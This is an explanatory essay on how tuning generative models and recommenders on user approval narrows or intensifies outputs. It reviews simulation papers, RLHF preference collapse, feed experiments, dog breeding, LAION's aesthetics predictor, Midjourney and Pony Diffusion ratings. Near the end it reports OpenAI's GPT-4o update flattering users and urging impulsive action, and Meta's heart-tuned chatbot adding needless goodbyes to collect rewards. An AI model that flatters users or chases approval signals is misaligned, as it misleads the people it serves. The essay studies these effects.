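People who see thousands of ornate images may come to like them more. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) include this effect in the retraining cycle they model in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. They describe an output by its features, such as subject or style, and tastes by how strongly users favour each feature. After each round of retraining, tastes move a set fraction of the way towards the average features of the new model's output.

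If users' tastes stay fixed, the output with the highest reward eventually dominates, even if it starts out rare. An early lead can matter more when tastes shift toward what the model produces. Wei and colleagues proved that, without reference data, an output can take over completely if it starts out common enough and users' tastes are already close enough to it. Different starting points could therefore lead to different outputs taking over. Since enthusiasts often arrive first, they could push the model in a direction that later users learn to like.

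To test this, Wei and colleagues used CIFAR-10 again, running 20 rounds with simulated users. When the users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplane pictures rose from about 10% to over 95%. Cat pictures came to dominate when the users initially preferred cats. With 90% reference data, all ten classes stayed close to equal in both cases.

The experiment shows that different starting tastes lead to different results, but it's weak evidence that changing tastes make the problem worse. The simulated users already wanted only airplanes, and their tastes moved just 1% of the way towards the model's output each round. Users whose tastes never changed would have produced nearly the same result. Wei and colleagues tried other speeds and found that they mainly affected how fast tastes moved. A better test would start with users who had only a slight preference and check whether seeing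 the model's pictures strengthened it.

The proof that reference data leads to one stable outcome also allows far less curated data than the experiment did. When choices are as predictable as those of the simulated users, the proof holds only if fewer than one picture in ten billion is curated. The model was stable in the experiment with one in ten, so the proof's condition is far too strict to tell a developer how much reference data to use.

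In another experiment, Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to remain at least 8% of the output while users favoured airplanes. When half of the training set was reference data divided equally between the ten classes, each of the four fell short, at between 5.9% and 7.7%. When the researchers chose the mixture to protect those four classes, each stayed above 8% with reference data making up only a third of the training set. This works only if the developer knows which classes or styles are at risk of disappearing.

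Changing tastes also make drift harder to define. If users grow to love ornate images because they rarely see anything else, a later survey will correctly show that the model suits them, even though they might have been just as happy with plain images and would not have chosen the change in advance. To detect the change, a developer needs a record of what people preferred before they used the model.

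### When different groups select in turn

Enthusiasts are seldom the only people selecting outputs. The company usually chooses some itself, and other companies' models may supply part of the training data. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies a cycle in which a model's owner picks outputs for training and the public then picks from what the new model produces.

Variety disappears fastest when the owner and the public have the same favourites, because every selection favours the same outputs. If they share only some favourites, only the shared ones survive. An image generator whose owner likes ornate or colourful pictures, and whose users like colourful or realistic ones, would end up producing colourful pictures. The ornate and realistic ones would disappear even if the side that didn't favour them only liked them less. Falahati and colleagues conclude that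 when the two sides share no favourites, the owner determines the range of outputs and the public can only choose within it.

That last result depends on how the cycle is set up. The model learns directly from the owner's picks, while the public's picks reach it only through the pool of data for later rounds. If the model trained on each side's picks in turn, with many options each time, every output's probability would be multiplied by both sides' exp(reward). The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so neither side would have priority, and the model would increasingly favor the outputs with the highest total reward. Enthusiasts' power over a model therefore depends partly on where in the process the company uses their picks.

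Falahati and colleagues also proved that when the two sides' favourites differ, their kind of cycle can't do all three of these things at once: keep the outputs that only one side favours, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same result from any starting model. The theorem covers repeated Bradley–Terry selection in which curated outputs eventually dominate the original data, so it doesn't apply when a developer adds fresh reference data in every round.

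The paper's text experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and the two sides judged sentences only by length. When both wanted exactly four words, the model's average reached four within ten rounds. When they wanted different lengths, the average also ended at around four. The paper gives the owner's preferred length as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so it is unclear whether the owner's preference prevailed.

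Selection by another model's users can make a model worse for its own users. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, trained two image models partly on each other's output. One model's simulated users liked warm colours and the other's liked cool ones. The researchers then added 2,000 more curated pictures to each round of the warm model's training. This made the model better for its own users when no more than 30% of the generated pictures in its training data came from the other model. When the share was larger, the extra pictures made it worse, because many of them reflected the taste of the other model's users.

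Something similar could happen when a company trains on pictures from the web. A developer might add the images in JourneyDB because Midjourney's users had selected them. But if the developer's own customers have different tastes, carefully selected data could be worse than unselected data. Zhang and colleagues found no such effect on the main scores when two small language models, one for summarising articles and one for rephrasing short texts, trained on each other's data. Each model learned mostly things that were irrelevant to its own task.

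### Collapse in a single round

RLHF can suppress a minority preference even without repeated selection. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) begins with a question that has two answers, one of which 51% of people prefer. A model trained only to maximise reward will give that answer every time. The penalty for moving away from the old model prevents this, but it can also preserve any strong bias the old model may have had.

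When β is 1, the tuned model's odds of giving one answer over another equal the old model's odds multiplied by the odds that people prefer that answer. Suppose the old model, when asked for a drink suggestion, suggests coffee nine times as often as tea, but 60% of people prefer tea. The new odds of coffee are 9 × (40/60), or 6 to 1, so the tuned model suggests coffee 86% of the time even though the reward model matches people's preferences exactly.

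Lowering β gives people's preferences more weight, but it also exaggerates them. With β at 0.1, the same model would suggest tea 86% of the time. Some value in between would give the correct 60%, but no single β can match people's preferences on every question, because the right value depends on how often the old model gave each answer.

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the original model almost never gives one of the answers and RLHF can't restore it. They generated pairs of answers with two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs the model was far more likely to produce one answer than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more moderate. Length may be part of the reason, since a long answer involves many word choices, which makes any particular long answer very unlikely. The test also counts two long answers as different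 when they express the same opinion in different words, so it probably overstates how often a whole point of view disappears.

One proposed remedy replaces the penalty for departing from the original model with a bonus for variety. In theory, the tuned model then gives each answer exactly as often as the reward model's preferences imply. In practice, the method keeps the penalty for answers that were very unlikely under the original model, because otherwise the tuned model could produce nonsense. On a measure where zero is a perfect match with the reward model, the method lowered Llama-2-7B's score from 2.23 to 1.57 and OPT-1.3B's from 1.16 to 0.68.

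The ideal version of the method would reduce the image generator's share of ornate images from 99%, with β at 0.1, to 61%, which matches the ratings. It would not reduce the share to 44%, because the reward model still learned from people who gave a disproportionate number of ratings.

### When dissatisfied users leave

All of these calculations keep the same people in the population, but people who dislike a model can stop using it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens when a developer trains on data from current users and the badly served ones leave. They describe the size of each group like this:

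users next round = users now × share who stay + new arrivals

The share of a group's users who stay falls as the model makes more errors for that group. In one simulation, two groups began at the same size, and a simple classifier was about equally accurate for both. Users left in proportion to its errors, and 1,000 new users joined each group in every round. By chance, one group became slightly smaller. The next model had less data from that group and made more errors for it, so more of its members left. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data came from that group.

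Two groups that start out equal may therefore not stay equal. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that equality is unstable when improving the model for one group harms the other enough and people are quick enough to leave. The danger is smaller if one model can serve both groups well. For example, people who like plain pictures have much less reason to leave an image generator that reliably draws them on request.

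The researchers also tested an autocomplete system on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They collected 1,000 responses from workers who typed tweets in either African-American English or standard American English, then rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. With ordinary training, about 70% of those typing the African-American English tweets would have stayed. A method that gives more weight to the examples a model handles worst raised this to about 85%, with only a slight loss for the other group. The researchers simulated the long-run effects from these answers, and nobody actually left. The workers were also copying tweets assigned to them, so they may not have spoken the dialect themselves.

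Users who leave would add to the image generator's drift in a way that is hard to see. Suppose the model has become mostly ornate, and 30% of the people who prefer plain images leave while everyone else stays. If the remaining users rate as often as before, ornate images now win 69% of the ratings instead of 61%, although nobody has changed their mind. The share of users who prefer ornate images also rises from 44% to 53%, or 440 of the remaining 832. A perfect random survey of current users would find that most of them like the dominant style, but it would miss the 168 people who left because of it.

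## Feedback loops in recommender systems and show breeding

The evidence for intensification so far comes from theorems, small models and simulated users. Recommender systems have run a similar cycle on real people for years, and animal breeders have run one for much longer. If repeated selection by approval usually leads to extremes, we should see them in both cases.

### How clicks become recommendations

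A recommender system predicts which videos, posts or products each person will click, watch or share, and puts the items with the highest predictions at the top. People mostly choose from those items, and the system retrains on their choices. A click therefore depends partly on the person's taste and partly on how an earlier version ranked the item. Developers who treat every click as pure taste will train the next version partly on the last one's rankings.

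Unlike an image generator, a recommender doesn't make the items it shows, so it can't show anything more extreme than what people have posted. New posts arrive constantly and can work a little like reference data, although creators may learn to post what the system promotes.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated the feedback loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items appeared in each round, and each user picked one based on its appeal and its position in the list. A user would choose the tenth item over the first only if they found it about six times as appealing.

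The researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and compared the overlap in their picks with the overlap under perfect recommendations. When a system trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. When it retrained every round, the overlap kept growing, with no matching gain for the users. This happened with all four ordinary kinds of recommender tested. The users who benefited least from a system also tended to be those whose behaviour had become too similar to that of the user they were paired with.

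The simulation shows a loss of variety, which is only one part of intensification. But the loss came from retraining on clicks without accounting for what people had been able to see, and it required no enthusiasts and no change in anyone's taste.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, added changing tastes. In their simulation, a person's interest in an item goes up by δ (delta) after a click and down by δ if the person sees the item and doesn't click. On average, each showing changes the person's interest by:

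δ × (2 × chance of a click − 1)

The chance of a click rises with interest. If δ is positive, someone who clicks more than half the time becomes more interested and clicks even more, while someone who clicks less than half the time loses interest. Jiang and colleagues proved that under conditions like these, interest eventually grows or falls without limit if the system keeps showing the item.

They then simulated five systems that each chose five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Four of them quickly narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest with clicking. The fifth, which chose at random, changed people's interests much more slowly. A growing supply of new items slowed the change in all the systems and stopped the runaway in some of them. A little randomness sped up the change in a system that had exact information about the user's interests, because it helped the system find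 items whose appeal could grow even faster.

The runaway result assumes that clicking makes people keener. If δ is negative, as when someone tires of a song, the same formula moves interest back towards the middle. The theorem doesn't show which case is more common, and the simulation had no real users.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, used theory and simulation to work out when a common type of recommender would strengthen users' existing preferences as they drifted towards what it showed them. In a live test on a large video service, reducing the amount of potentially objectionable content shown increased engagement by up to 2%. A company may therefore be able to limit amplification without losing its users' attention, but the test provides little evidence of how often amplification happens.

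### What people click and what they say they want

Real platforms select for things their users don't ask for. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users judged the tweets in random order.

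The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Users wanted to see the ranked tweets very slightly more overall, by 0.06, but they wanted to see the ranked political tweets less than the recent political ones, by 0.18.

Milli and colleagues also sorted each person's tweets, about 20, by what that person had asked to see. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, but mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents was about as common as in Twitter's selection. Explicit ratings may therefore correct one fault of engagement data but leave people with more of what they already believe.

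The type of engagement also matters. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. Users' own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values that X's ranking promoted.

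People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies did not, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, seven replies count for about twice as much as 93 likes. Epstein and colleagues suggest that when people reply angrily, they are shown more posts that they will reply to angrily, but they haven't tested this.

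Both studies are good evidence that ranking by engagement favours things people don't say they want, but they measured feeds over too short a period to show whether this mismatch grows with each round of retraining.

### When the keenest users steer the ranking

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025) ran a small feedback loop with human participants in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. Participants saw ten articles about the same event, from outlets across the political spectrum. They clicked on one and said whether they would like or share it on social media.

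In a first experiment, 432 people saw the articles in random order. About half of those with strong left-wing or right-wing views would have liked or shared the article they chose, compared with 30% to 40% of moderates and centrists. People with strong views were the enthusiasts in this experiment because they gave more of the feedback that platforms value most.

In the second experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed with every choice. Some lists ranked items by clicks alone and were the same for everyone. In the others, a click followed by a like or share counted 101 times as much as a click alone. Left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers each had their own version of these lists, based only on their group's choices. About 250 people used each list, one after another.

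Left-leaning and right-leaning readers both clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side with the second kind of list. Most of these additional clicks replaced clicks on centrist news. For right-leaning readers, far-right articles had an average position of 3.2 out of 10, compared with 7.7 on the shared lists. Centrists' choices didn't change significantly.

Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles the problem of enthusiasts tuning a model. A group that gave more feedback changed what other people saw, and those people then chose differently. Because each reader used a given list only once, the change doesn't depend on anyone's tastes shifting over time.

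But the shared lists were also a feedback loop, and centrist articles rose to the top of them, with an average rank of 2.4, so repeated selection by itself didn't favour political extremes. The experiment changed personalisation and the reward for likes and shares together, so it can't separate their effects. In simulations based on the first group's behaviour, both had an effect, but personalisation had the larger one. Extremism and polarisation levelled off after 200 to 300 readers.

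### YouTube viewers' own choices

Recent evidence gives little support to the claim that YouTube's recommender leads people to extremes, the best-known accusation of this kind. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020, including the recommendations YouTube showed them. They used experts' lists to identify "alternative" channels, which try to legitimise discredited views, and extremist channels.

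A small group of people who had already expressed high levels of racial or gender resentment accounted for most of the viewing. They often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other websites. Only 3% of participants who didn't subscribe to any of the channels watched a video from one after a recommendation.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to find out what people would have watched if they had left the choice to YouTube. They took the viewing histories of 125 real users, most of them heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each user, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each account. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen, while the other three followed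 YouTube's recommendations in different ways.

The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had, especially when that person watched a lot of far-right content. In another test, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. After about 30 videos, far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from the sidebar, though a few remained on the homepage.

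These results are strong evidence against the idea that YouTube simply pulls passive viewers towards extremes, but weaker evidence about feedback loops, because the automated accounts had no tastes. A real viewer might pick the most partisan of 20 suggestions, see a new set based on that pick, and choose the most partisan again. Studies of real viewers are therefore more relevant. Hosseinmardi and colleagues report that earlier studies of this kind, which lasted many months, found no average rise in radical viewing.

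Both experiments also came after YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 to promote less borderline content. Chen and colleagues note that some viewers may have become radicalised before then, but nobody can rerun the old system to check. If it did push people towards extremes, the later results suggest that a company can greatly reduce the problem by changing what its system promotes.

### Changing the feed on live platforms

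The most direct way to measure a feed's effect is to give some people a different one. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones and found no effect on their political attitudes. But the ranked feeds could have influenced those attitudes before the experiment, and switching feeds may not reverse that influence.

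*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment in 2023 that tested switching between the chronological and ranked feeds, in both directions, with 4,965 American users. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved users' opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the other way produced no comparable change. Neither switch significantly affected hostility between supporters of the two parties.

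Part of the explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was turned off, so their chronological feeds still reflected its influence. New ratings that a developer collects to escape a feedback loop could similarly reflect the old model's influence.

Other researchers have rearranged feeds through browser extensions, without the platforms' help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X for ten days in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. According to Northeastern University, people who saw hostile political content less often became about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw it more often became about two points cooler.

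A much longer trial had a similar effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings with 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit over six months. The rankings promoted news, constructive posts or posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, they narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 points out of 100. People spent 0.32 more minutes a day on X but less time on Facebook and Reddit, and they reported slightly worse experiences overall.

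If small effects built up steadily, six months of a different feed should have done much more than ten days. The two trials show no sign of this, though the comparison is rough because they used different rankings and different users. Both trials changed only what each participant saw on a computer and couldn't change what everyone else posted. Stray and colleagues think that creators' responses to a new ranking could matter more than its direct effect on readers. A loop that worked mainly through creators would be almost undetectable in experiments like these.

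### Fanciers and show judges

Breeding makes this missing part of the loop easier to see, because the judges' choices determine which animals exist. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin quoted a saying that fanciers, people who breed animals as a hobby, "do not and will not admire a medium standard, but like extremes". In his example of tumbler pigeons, one fancier notices a bird with a slightly short beak, and another notices one with a slightly long beak. Each keeps breeding from the birds that show the chosen feature most strongly, until one line has very short beaks and the other very long ones. Both neglect the birds in between, which tend to disappear.

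In the basic theory of curation, selection stops at whatever people like best. But if people prefer whatever goes a little beyond what they are used to, as these fanciers do, their favourite moves each time the population reaches it.

Drake and Klingenberg (2008) measured this kind of change in *The Pace of Morphological Change*, using 47 St Bernard skulls spanning nearly 120 years. The skulls became broader, and the angle between the nose and the forehead became steeper. The breed's written standard described these features, and the researchers attributed the change to breeders selecting for them. Bulldogs and pugs are more familiar cases, with faces so short that many have trouble breathing.

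Show breeding resembles model tuning in some important ways. In both, a small group of enthusiasts picks the winners, the winners supply much of the next generation, and the judges mostly reward what they can see in a few minutes. The number of rounds is also not very different. At four or five years per generation, 120 years of dog breeding is about 25 to 30 generations, while Midjourney has reached version 8. Breeding can also produce animals unlike any in the original population by combining features that were previously separate. A model that generalises from users' picks might do the same, a possibility that the simplest mathematical models of curation leave out.

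Inbreeding is a major difference between show breeding and model tuning. *Population Structure and Inbreeding from Pedigree Analysis of Purebred Dogs* (Calboli, Sampson and colleagues, 2008) covers ten breeds in the records of Britain's Kennel Club. Seven of them lost more than 90% of their unique genetic variants over six generations. Mating close relatives can also spread diseases that no judge favoured, and breeders can restore lost variants only by bringing in other dogs. A developer whose model has lost variety can restart from the old model and its data.

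Show judges also work from a written standard. This can encourage exaggeration if it describes the ideal face as "short" without setting a limit, but breed clubs can correct it. The Kennel Club revised its standards in 2009 to discourage features that harm dogs' health. People who pick their favourite of four AI images have no written standard, so their taste can drift further with fashion.

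## What happened to image generators and chatbots tuned on users' approval

Developers have put image generators and chatbots through the same kind of selection as news feeds and show dogs, and some have had to undo the results. Collecting ratings from a random sample of users instead of enthusiasts might not have helped, because almost everyone rates quickly, often before finding out whether an answer was true or a piece of advice worked.

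If other users, seeing the same output at the same moment, would have rated it differently, the harm in that case came from who did the rating. Otherwise, it came from how people rate in general or from what the developer did with the ratings. Few companies have published enough to show which cause applies.

### The taste behind Stable Diffusion

The best-documented case is LAION's aesthetics predictor, the small model used to select training images for the first version of Stable Diffusion. Taylor and colleagues traced the three sets of rated images it was trained on.

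| Set | Images | Average ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (contest photographs) | 255,530 | 210 | Users of a photography contest website |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (AI-generated images) | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos (logos from the web) | 26,730 | 1.5 | 18 LAION volunteers |

The Simulacra volunteers used a bot on the chat service Discord to generate images and score them from 1 to 10. The 50 most active gave 87.4% of the ratings, or about 3,000 each, while the other 244 gave about 90 each. The dataset's documentation includes a warning that the volunteers were mostly AI developers and enthusiasts, whose taste would lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric, etc."

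If the predictor had a dominant taste, it is at least as likely to have come from the photographers as from the "handful of esoteric nerds" whom Buschek and Thorp partly blame for the result in *Models All The Way Down*. About 60% of the predictor's training images came from the photography contest, where each score was an average of some 210 votes.

The photographers were hardly representative of the public either. Buschek and Thorp found on the contest site's leaderboard that the top 50 reviewers had given more than 7.5 million reviews, about 150,000 each. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe. With 210 votes per photograph, one person's unusual opinion mattered little, but the ratings would have fully reflected a taste that most of the site's users shared.

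LAION combined the sets in a way that gave the AI enthusiasts far more weight than their share of the ratings. The predictor learned from one score per image, whether that score came from one person or from 210. The two volunteer sets supplied about 0.4% of the ratings but 40% of the images, so one rating from a Simulacra volunteer counted well over a hundred times as much as one vote in the contest.

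Taylor and colleagues also write that a single person chose most of the ratings in the two volunteer sets. Their figures show only that most images in those sets had a single rating, and different people could have rated different images.

### What the predictor preferred

Taylor and colleagues tested which images the predictor scored highly by running it on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art. They counted how many scored at least 6.5, a common cutoff for high quality.

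Only 177 of the museum's images reached it, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the museum's African, Oceanian, Islamic or Egyptian collections. On WikiArt, the predictor scored 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, at 6.5 or higher, but only one of 762 by Picasso. None of 4,968 abstract paintings scored 6 or higher. In LAION's own data, images whose captions mentioned women were more likely than chance to make the 6.5 cutoff, while those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to.

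A fondness for realistic landscapes, city views and portraits looks more like the taste of a photography contest than an especially nerdy or esoteric one. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the large share of photographs may explain it. Neither art collection was a good test of a taste for fantasy illustration. The surrealist works of Salvador Dalí may be the closest thing to such a test, and none of the 479 reached a score of 6.5.

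The cultural bias is also harder to establish than the count of 177 suggests. The museum's collection from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania had a median score of 4.71, far below the 5.73 for European paintings. But European sculpture and decorative arts had a median of 4.72. Much of the gap may therefore come from paintings scoring higher than photographs of objects, as Taylor and colleagues partly acknowledge. The filter could still do harm, because it would leave fewer images of African art in a model's training data whatever the reason for the low scores.

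The 6.5 cutoff is also much stricter than the one that mattered most for Stable Diffusion. According to Schuhmann, only 625,000 images scored 6.5 or higher, while the first version of Stable Diffusion trained on the 600 million that scored 5 or higher. The audit found similar patterns in the art collections at a cutoff of 6, but the findings about captions may not hold at lower cutoffs.

Two of the problems would have arisen even if the contest voters had been perfectly representative. Visitors to the contest site judged how good a photograph was for a theme, such as skyscapes, and photographs for unpleasant themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. The predictor treated those scores as measures of how much people liked each image. Unconventional photographs also tended to split the voters, and averaging turned strong disagreement into a middling score.

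LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, trained several versions of the predictor and chose the one whose rankings looked best to him, although others predicted people's ratings slightly more accurately.

The evidence doesn't show how to divide the blame among the photographers, the AI enthusiasts and Schuhmann. Since the rated images are public, someone could train one predictor on each set and repeat the audit on all three. If the predictor trained only on contest photographs also scored Cortès high and Picasso low, the AI enthusiasts would deserve little of the blame.

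### Midjourney's tired raters

Midjourney relies on its users' taste more openly. In *New Style Refs and the return of free GPU hours*, the company told users that their ratings would improve its algorithms, help fill its public gallery and support a planned personalization feature. It also revived the daily prize of free computing time for the top 2,000 raters. It warned that using bots or pressing buttons at random could get people banned, which suggests that some raters had cared more about winning the prize than giving their opinion.

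The pseudonymous writer Gwern rated 5,445 pairs of images in about a week, before Midjourney's version 7, and described the experience in a forum comment. He easily got into the daily top group and took this as a sign that Midjourney had too few raters. This fits the worry about a small, busy minority of raters, although he was only guessing at the numbers.

Most of Gwern's criticism was about the rating task. Midjourney showed him pairs of images that differed in every way, such as a photograph of a swimsuit model and an abstract painting, so his choices revealed little about what he liked. A comparison gives one bit of information when the two choices are equally likely, but less than 0.29 bits on average when the system can predict the answer with 95% confidence. Gwern thought 50 well-chosen pairs might reveal more about his preferences than the 1,500 or more the system was using.

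The long, dull task also changed his answers. He disliked Midjourney's usual look of bright colours and a single central figure, often a sexualised woman, but after many ratings he had to force himself not to pick "the glossy, high-quality, yet extremely uncreative" image. By his own account, he was one of the users he blamed for pulling image generators towards the lowest common denominator.

This is only one person's report, but it's unusually useful because it distinguishes what he likes from what he clicked. If someone who can't stand glossy pictures ends up choosing them when tired, replacing him with a more typical user would not solve the problem, though shorter sessions might. The prize for rating the most encourages longer sessions, and Midjourney also told people which keys to press to go fastest.

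Gwern also suggested changing the goal. A user who generates 100 images and keeps one cares about the best of them, but tuning a model to win the average comparison does little to reward risky images. The goal would have this flaw even if the raters were perfectly representative and attentive.

When Midjourney prepared to make version 7 the default, it said in *Rank images from all time!* that many people were still "enchanted" by earlier models, and asked users to rate images from every version so that it could recover some of the "old MJ magic". Repeated tuning may have removed something people valued, but the attachment to earlier models could also be nostalgia, or the loss could be a side effect of building a new model. The announcement gives no figures that would help to decide.

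### Profiles for people who rate

Midjourney's *V7 Rating Party* asked raters to fill in a demographic survey so that the company could balance its default style "across all the types of people in our community". Reweighting the ratings this way could help if, say, young men rate more than older women. But the survey, like the rating, is voluntary, and reweighting leaves out the tastes of people who never rate.

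Midjourney's bigger response was to let users have their own style. A request for "a cat in a garden" leaves most of the picture undecided, and Midjourney used to fill those gaps with its community's combined preferences, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*. With personalization, it fills them with preferences learned from the user's own ratings and likes. A setting from 0 to 1,000 controls how strongly those preferences apply.

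Gwern found that this helped him escape the usual look, though he noticed little benefit after about 400 ratings. Another user replied that his own profile had somehow captured his taste, even though he disliked most of the images he had ranked to create it.

At launch, personalization needed at least 200 ratings or likes. Users who gave fewer kept the default style, which other people's ratings had shaped. The feature therefore gave the most help to people who already had the most influence over the default. Personal profiles can't replace a default that suits people who don't rate.

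It is not known whether Midjourney's most enthusiastic raters have different tastes from its other subscribers. The company could find out by asking a random group of subscribers to rate a few dozen of the same image pairs that the enthusiasts rated, early in a session and without rewarding speed.

### One person's score of nine

Users of Pony Diffusion, a popular image model for drawing cartoon ponies, animal characters and anime, add tags such as "score_9" to their requests to get better pictures. In some early versions, the scores came from votes on fan websites.

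The model's developer, AstraliteHeart, gave up on those votes. In *What is score_9 and how to use it in Pony Diffusion*, an article on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, the developer explains that fans gave higher scores to sexual content and favourite characters, whatever the quality of the drawing. An image's age also affected its score, and a score of 100 could be exceptional on one site and average on another.

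For version 6, AstraliteHeart spent weeks scoring about 20,000 images alone, then trained a predictor to score the rest. PurpleSmartAI's *Pony Diffusion V6*, the model's official page, states that the 2.6 million training images were ranked by the author's personal preferences.

The extra votes for favourite characters fairly clearly reflect who did the rating, since people outside the fandom presumably have no favourites. But the evidence is the developer's impression, with no published comparison. The remedy replaced the crowd of enthusiasts with one enthusiast who knew what the scores were supposed to measure. In *Towards Pony Diffusion V7*, AstraliteHeart planned to add ratings from an arena-style contest between images and a few more days of personal labelling for version 7.

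### The update that flattered everyone

Chatbots raise a different problem, because an answer can please people and still be bad for them. This is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user instead of telling the truth or giving good advice.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within four days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

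Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the model did well on standard tests, none of the release checks measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

If OpenAI chose this small group of test users at random, as companies normally do in such trials, the group's approval suggests that ordinary users also liked the flattering version, at least for a while. The problem would then be how people judge a chatbot over a few days. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, supports this reading. In it, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

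OpenAI has not said which users gave the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it trained on, or how they differed from other users. Nor has it said whether the trial's favorable results came from all users' patterns of use or mainly from those ratings. Some users liked GPT-4o enough to campaign for it when OpenAI later tried to retire it, so opinions of its manner clearly varied.

No one can tell from OpenAI's account how much harm the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did by themselves. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would need to train the same model with and without them, then train a third version on ratings weighted to match all its users.

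One of its remedies was a new testing phase for people who wanted to give direct feedback before a release. These testers would be even more self-selected than the users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They might notice flattery sooner than others, or they might like the model more and be more willing to forgive it.

### Training a chatbot to be loved

Meta has published the kind of experiment that OpenAI's account lacks. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, then tuned three versions of a chatbot, varying only the weight given to this prediction.

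Users give a heart to about one message in a thousand, and the hearts are concentrated in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. To give the reward model enough examples, the team built a training set of a million replies in which one in ten had a heart.

The method increased the number of hearts, as intended. In a live test with at least a million requests for each version, the version with the strongest weighting got 28% more hearts than the one with no weighting, and a moderately weighted version got 9.7% more. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they did not get longer.

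The 28% increase was from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to about 1,280. To get the extra 280, Meta changed the tone of all the messages. A reward model trained on expert annotators' choices also scored the strongest version 16% lower for helpfulness and the moderate version 4% lower. Those results are hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, which says that the tuned models maintained helpfulness and safety.

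The strongest version also began to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, sometimes in every reply, because messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart. People often give one at the end of a pleasant chat. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. Both tuned versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

The goodbyes almost certainly came from how people rate. A heart at the end of a chat may be thanks for the whole conversation, but the training counted it as praise for the last message. Any group of users who gave hearts at the end would have had the same effect on the model.

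The shift towards companionship is harder to explain. A small group of people who treat the chatbot as a friend may have given most of the hearts, or nearly everyone may give hearts in emotional conversations and hardly ever for a good answer about tax. The researchers counted messages rather than people, so their figures fit both explanations.

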